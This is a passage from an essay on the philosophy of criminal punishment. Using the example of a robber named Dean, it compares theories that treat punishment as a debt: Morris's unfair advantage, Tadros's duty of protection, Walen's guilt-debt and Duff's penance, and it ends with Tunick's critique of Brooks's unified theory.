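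Deterrence itself may be a more stable source of agreement between the two theories. *Crime and punishment*, a post on the discussion site LessWrong, includes the argument that punishing people who can't respond to threats does nothing to deter people like them. A law designed to deter should therefore treat such offenders more lightly, and it needs some idea of culpability to identify them. But, as Hart objected to Bentham, punishing them may still deter others, especially if it stops those others from pretending that they can't respond to threats either.

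Practical agreement would still be useful, because legislators who will never agree about the purpose of punishment could vote for the same sentence for burglary, and someone attracted to both theories could often act without choosing between them. But this agreement would show only that the theories imply the same punishments in our circumstances. They would imply different punishments if people became more vengeful, more forgiving or easier to fool.

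A retributivist will also say that a utilitarian who follows public opinion punishes for the wrong reason, even when she imposes the right sentence. For example, she gives a burglar 3 years because his neighbours might otherwise stop calling the police, when the retributivist thinks her reason should be what he did to his victim. Jonathan Bennett makes the same complaint about a utilitarian who acquits an innocent man because of the effects of convicting him.

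Announcing her reason might even reduce the cooperation she wants. Robinson and his co-authors think that a legal system's reputation depends heavily on whether it seems to be trying to do justice. Citizens might trust judges less if they learned that those judges cared about desert only as a way to keep them cooperative. A utilitarian who accepts Robinson's argument may therefore want judges who believe in desert for its own sake. A consequentialist retributivist can be such a judge and say so openly, because she treats the public's cooperation as an additional reason to impose deserved punishment.

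## Punishment as a debt: making prevention part of what is deserved

A judge who follows Robinson's advice may be able to give a burglar the sentence he deserves and also reduce crime, but desert and crime reduction are still separate reasons for the sentence. Some philosophers have looked for one justification that covers both. They start from the idea that an offender owes something because of what he did, and some add that he can meet this obligation by helping to protect people from crime.

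Suppose Dean threatens a shopkeeper, Nora, with a knife and takes $1,000 from the till. The police arrest him, and Nora gets her money back. Most people would probably say that Dean still owes something, but it is less clear what, or to whom.

### An unfair advantage

According to Herbert Morris's theory of unfair advantage, Dean owes something to everyone who obeys the law. Punishment removes his advantage by "exacting the debt" (Morris, quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy). Returning the money doesn't remove it, because he still did as he pleased while others held back.

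Dean has this advantage whether or not punishing him prevents any crime. Even in Ezorsky's imaginary world, where punishment achieves nothing, a follower of Morris would have a reason to punish him, which makes the theory retributive. Future good matters in this theory mainly as the good that the law itself does, since Dean can hardly owe anyone for a law that benefits nobody.

The amount he owes depends on the size of his advantage, which is hard to measure. Michael Davis suggested measuring it by the price a licence to commit the crime would fetch at auction. Russ Shafer-Landau found this no more plausible, and it seems odd to base Dean's sentence on how much other people would pay to rob a shop.

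Critics such as Jean Hampton also object that free riding isn't what makes robbery wrong, since Dean mainly wronged Nora, not her law-abiding neighbours. Westen (2016), in *Retributive Desert as Fair Play*, replies that critics have not addressed the strongest form of Morris's theory. He thinks "paying back a debt" is an apt description of punishment, although Michael Moore called it a dead metaphor. In Westen's version, the benefit is the chance to live in a reasonably safe society, and Dean can't fairly claim it because he refused to do his share to make it possible. This version doesn't require Dean to have gained anything that other people want, but it still treats robbery as a failure to do one's share.

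A defender might answer that what Dean did to Nora explains why robbery is wrong, and his unfairness to everyone else explains only why the public may punish him for it. That seems a good answer, but it makes it even harder to explain how much to punish him. If the public's complaint is that Dean didn't restrain himself, his punishment should presumably depend on how heavy a burden of self-restraint he refused to carry. A desperate addict finds it much harder not to steal than a bored rich man does, so if both steal, the addict has refused the heavier burden and would seem to owe more. Measuring the debt by the harm instead would give more sensible sentences, but then the unfair advantage would no longer determine the amount.

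The theory also assumes that society already distributes its benefits and burdens fairly. Jeffrie Murphy, who took up Morris's idea in 1973, concluded that actual states have no right to punish without radical social reform. If Dean grew up with very little of the security and opportunity that the law is supposed to provide, it is doubtful that he has had more than his share.

### Protection owed to the victim

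Victor Tadros, who denies that anyone's suffering is good in itself, thinks that Dean owes protection, first of all to Nora. In an essay for Oxford University Press's blog, Tadros imagines that he has seriously assaulted someone and could now protect her from a second attacker. He can't undo the assault, but he ought to protect her, even if he has to sacrifice a lot to do so. Similarly, Dean can't undo the robbery, but he ought to help protect Nora from other robbers, which he can do by undergoing a punishment that deters them. If he refuses, the state may punish him anyway. Tadros thinks this doesn't use Dean merely as a means, as critics of deterrence complain, because the state makes him serve an end that he already has a duty to serve.

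But most of the people Dean's punishment protects will be strangers, and Nora may never meet another robber. A Rutgers review of *The Ends of Harm* describes how Tadros gets from a duty to one victim to a general system. Suppose Carl has robbed Omar, and that Dean can protect Omar while Carl can protect Nora. Each robber should then agree to cover the other's duty. If all offenders do the same, they create a system of deterrent punishment, and the state has a reason to run it so that offenders honour their duties fairly and reliably.

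The amount depends on how much harm Dean has a duty to bear. Tadros (2015), in *Response to Blumenson*, sets a maximum linked to the harm that someone could permissibly have done to the offender to stop the crime. That can be more than the harm the crime itself would have caused. Suppose the robbery does Nora 10 units of harm, but she could permissibly have done Dean 30 units of harm to prevent it. If he later bears 12 units of harm to compensate her, the state can impose at most 18 more. In one of Tadros's examples, a gang member assaults a woman, realizes that this was wrong, and protects her from the other three members, suffering as much as anyone could permissibly have made him suffer to stop his assault. Tadros thinks it would be wrong to punish him as well. A positive retributivist may find this harder to accept, since nobody has punished him for the assault.

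If punishing offenders did no good, Tadros would not punish them. He writes that if state punishment doesn't reduce crime, it "ought to be abandoned". He also admits that nobody can properly test whether it does, because there is no large and reasonably just liberal society without a system of punishment to use as a comparison. (In the blog essay he is more confident, and says that few people could deny that criminal justice systems deter crime.)

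Tadros does not think his theory is retributivist, even though Dean's past guilt is essential to it. He argues that people acquire duties because of what they have done, and that saying they deserve to acquire them adds nothing. If a retributivist defined "what Dean deserves" as whatever duties he now has, Tadros thinks she would be accepting his theory and mangling the terminology. The theory isn't consequentialist either, since the state may not harm someone just because this does more good than harm. The innocent man the judge could frame has no duty to die to protect others from a mob, so she may not hang him.

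This protection may have limits. Tomlin (2017), in *Innocence Lost*, argues that in extreme cases the duty view can't distinguish punishing the guilty from punishing the innocent. If the mob were about to kill a million people, perhaps even an innocent man would have a duty to give up his life. The judge could then justify hanging him as she justifies punishing Dean, by saying that she is only making him do his duty. Someone who cares about desert can at least say that the innocent man doesn't deserve to hang.

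### Whether Nora can let him off

Ferzan (2013), in *Rethinking The Ends of Harm*, raises a different problem. If Dean owes a duty to Nora, it seems that she should decide what he does for her. She might want him to protect her or to wash her car. The state instead makes this decision and uses what Dean owes her to deter crime in general. Ferzan concludes that Tadros's account, which was meant to avoid using offenders, ends up using their victims.

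Tadros replies that a person who is owed something can't always exchange it for something else. If I promise to deliver a television to your house, I have to drive there, but you can't make me drive somewhere else instead. Any harm to Dean must also be proportionate to its purpose, and getting cars cleaned isn't important enough to justify prison. There are also good reasons to let the state decide. Offenders might threaten victims who had the power to release them, angry victims might ask for too much, and Nora has her own duties to help protect other people. Because she also benefits from living under a system of punishment, Tadros doesn't think it is asking much of her to leave the decision to the state.

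This deals well with the car, but less well with a victim who wants nothing. If Nora forgives Dean and says he no longer owes her any protection, she isn't asking the state to do anything disproportionate. Tadros has to say that her duties to other people prevent her from releasing Dean, or that he owed something to those people all along. Either way, Dean now seems to owe much of the debt to the public.

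Ferzan also objects that rich offenders could escape punishment by fully compensating their victims, and that attempted crimes that cause no harm create no duty to repair it. Tadros answers the first objection well in *Punishment and the Appropriate Response to Wrongdoing* (2017). He argues that serious wrongdoers have duties beyond full compensation, so a millionaire who pays his victim without noticing the expense still has to do more. Attempts are more difficult. A man who fires at a sleeping stranger and misses has no harm to repair. According to Ferzan, Tadros tries to justify punishing him partly by the security resources that such crimes divert. She objects that the resulting sentence would have little connection to the crime the man attempted.

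### A debt to the public

In *Punishment, Penalty, and Incapacitation* (2026), Alec Walen holds that Dean owes the public a "guilt-debt" from the start. On the Stanford Encyclopedia's account, a person who culpably commits a serious public wrong owes this debt to the political community, and the state has a duty to censure him and to collect as much of the debt as it can while respecting his dignity. The duty rests partly on the state's interest in upholding just laws and partly on its commitment to reconciling offenders with the community. Since Dean owes the public directly, Walen doesn't have to explain how Nora's claim passes to the state. He can also explain how a crime with no individual victim can create a debt.

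The public can collect the debt in several ways. Dean might have to pay a fine, do unpaid public service, or take part in treatment that addresses the causes of his crime. Or he might endure hardship that deters other people from robbery, which is useful to the public in much the same way as a fine. Walen does not think the purpose is to make Dean suffer, or even feel guilty. He argues that punishment is poorly designed for producing guilt, and that the state could not make it much better at this while respecting people's autonomy.

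The amount of the debt matches the seriousness of the culpable wrong. Walen means this mainly as a ranking, so Dean owes more than a shoplifter and less than a murderer, but he thinks it also gives a rough guide to absolute amounts. Difficulty of detection therefore doesn't increase the debt. Goldman's thief, whose deserved fine was too small to deter him, would still owe only what matches the seriousness of his theft.

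If punishment did no good, the theory would give a less definite answer than either Morris's or Tadros's. Dean would still be guilty, and the state would still have a reason to censure him. But if his years in prison deterred nobody, reformed nobody and had no other benefit, it is hard to see what the public would have collected from him. He would still owe his debt, as a bankrupt does even when his creditors gain nothing by pursuing him. The state could still fine him or have him clean the streets, because these benefit the public even if they prevent no crime.

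Walen regards his theory as retributive because the punishment is what Dean deserves for a past wrong. An obvious objection is that he has changed what desert means. Deterrence is normally the utilitarian's reason for punishing, and many retributivists think a robber deserves to suffer, or to have a worse life, whether or not this affects other robbers. According to the encyclopedia, however, many retributivists have given up the focus on suffering, and the idea of offenders paying their debt to society is an old retributivist one.

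The reply is fair as history, but it leaves unclear how we know when the debt has been paid. Suppose Dean and Carl are equally guilty of the same crime. A television programme about Dean's trial frightens dozens of people out of robbing shops, while nobody hears about Carl. If the debt is an amount of benefit to the public, Dean has paid it after a few weeks and Carl may never finish, which can't be right, since they did the same thing. If the debt is an amount of hardship, they serve equal sentences, but then it looks very like ordinary deserved punishment, with the added requirement that the hardship be useful. Walen matches the debt to the wrong, which suggests the second reading. This view is consistent, and attractive to anyone who dislikes pointless punishment, but deterrence then affects only how Dean pays, not how much he owes.

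Walen justifies only some preventive measures as the collection of a debt. *Punishment, Penalty, and Incapacitation* gives three other grounds for restricting liberty, which Rutgers Law's *New Book* lists as forfeited rights, enforceable duties to restrict oneself, and a lack of accountability. Detaining Baker beyond the 4 years he deserves would need one of these three grounds.

### Censure and penance

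According to Antony Duff, Dean owes an apology above all. Duff holds that punishment uses "penitential burdens" to communicate the censure a crime deserves. He wants Dean to recognize what he did to Nora, repent, reform and make amends, so that he can be reconciled with her and the community. The Stanford Encyclopedia calls this a kind of secular penance. Months of unpaid work would keep Dean's attention on the robbery and give him a way to show that he is sorry.

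This theory connects past guilt with future good more closely than the other three do. A court can deter robbers by punishing an innocent man if they think he is guilty, but it can't bring him to repent of a robbery he didn't commit. Anyone who punishes to bring about repentance therefore has a reason to punish only the guilty, and doesn't need a separate rule to protect the innocent. Duff calls his theory retributive in the sense that punishment must be an appropriate response to the wrong, but adds that it is "not purely backward-looking". In 2024 he also accepted that punishment will always have some deterrent effect, as a secondary feature.

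Suppose Dean will certainly never repent. The state could still censure him, since he deserves it, and it is not foolish to give reasons to someone who probably won't listen. It is less clear that he should have to undergo a penance that everyone knows will mean nothing to him.

Even when an offender might listen, the state could condemn the robbery without imposing any further hardship. A court already condemns it by convicting Dean, and the judge could add a formal denunciation or a purely symbolic punishment. Duff answers that words are too easy to ignore, and that hardship makes Dean take repentance seriously and gives his apology a weight that a spoken one would lack.

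Critics doubt that a compulsory apology is worth much. They also say that the state must leave responsible adults free to remain unpersuaded, and that a liberal state shouldn't take such an interest in its citizens' characters. Nicola Lacey and Hanna Pickard argue that hard treatment interferes with the message, and that condemnation further alienates people who are probably already alienated. Eric Blumenson thinks that a state that fails to punish serious wrongs ignores them. Tadros replies that if I want to show that I take something seriously, I should be willing to bear a burden for it myself. A state that locks Dean up shows only that it is willing to burden Dean. It might show more concern for Nora by paying for better security at her shop.

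These objections make it doubtful that repentance requires prison, though they don't refute Duff's claim that hardship can help people repent. They also affect how much punishment he can justify. Metz (2000), in *Censure Theory and Intuitions About Punishment*, argues that the idea of censure explains better than theories of desert or fairness why there is always some reason to punish the guilty in proportion to their guilt. A graver wrong certainly calls for stronger condemnation. But stronger words could express that condemnation, and the time people need to repent doesn't correspond to how serious their wrong was. A man who kills in a rage may be horrified at once, while a stubborn shoplifter may take years to see that he did wrong.

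### Brooks, Tunick and theories with several aims

The political philosopher Thom Brooks tried in his book *Punishment* (2012) to combine retribution, deterrence and rehabilitation in one "unified" theory, which Tunick describes in a critical review, *Should We Aim for a Unified and Coherent Theory of Punishment?* Brooks calls the theory punitive restoration. He thinks that the purpose of punishment is to protect and restore legal rights. He also thinks that many people commit crimes because they feel they have no stake in society, so punishment should help bring them back into it, with less use of prison for crimes that aren't serious. In his view, an offender deserves punishment because he broke the law, whether or not what he did was immoral, and the severity of the punishment depends on the importance of the right he violated.

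Brooks says his theory is coherent, unlike the Model Penal Code's list of purposes, but Tunick thinks it has the same difficulty. Tunick compares Dean, ignoring the knife, with someone who steals $50,000. Both violated a right to property, so perhaps they should get the same punishment. If the aim is to bring them back into society, the sentence may depend more on whether one of them is an addict than on how much they stole. If the aim is to restore what the victims lost, the second thief has to pay fifty times as much. Tunick also considers a 14-year-old who commits murder. The boy is less responsible than an adult, which is a reason to punish him less. But he may be dangerous, and Brooks allows courts to treat such children as adults in exceptional cases. If the boy has a fatal illness and only months to live, he has no future stake in society to protect, but there are good reasons not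 to punish him as an adult.

Tunick doubts that Brooks's attempt to keep morality out of desert works any better. Murder and theft are equally illegal, but we punish murder more severely because it does more harm, and Tunick regards that as a moral judgment.

Societies developed punishment over a long time, as people with different goals compromised, so Tunick thinks it would be remarkable if a single coherent set of goals explained it all. He therefore doesn't conclude that Brooks should have found a better unified theory. He thinks we should reject "totalizing" theories, which are supposed to settle every question about punishment by themselves, such as Bentham's utilitarianism or a retributivism that ignores costs. The remaining theories describe a practice whose aims sometimes conflict, an incoherence he calls unavoidable and "not deeply problematic".

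He is right that the conflict isn't a serious fault, though "incoherence" seems too strong a word for it. A doctor who also wants to be a good mother will sometimes have to choose between a patient and a school play, but it isn't incoherent to want both. A theory of punishment can consistently give the state a reason to imprison Dean and a reason to let him go, though it would be inconsistent if it implied that the state must imprison him and also that it must not.

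In practice, it is hard to know what to do when the reasons for punishment conflict. Tadros has an answer, at least in outline. The offender's duty limits what the state may do to him, and the state decides how much to punish within that limit by considering prevention. Brooks and Tunick give no similar order of priority. Tunick says that a retributivist with several aims might reduce an offender's sentence in return for evidence against worse criminals, or might refuse, depending on how she weighs the competing values. He insists that she needn't be "a retributivist in the morning and a utilitarian in the afternoon", choosing whichever theory supports her gut instinct. But unless she can say roughly how much weight she gives each aim, the getaway driver's lawyer will find it hard to tell whether she has weighed them or followed her instinct.
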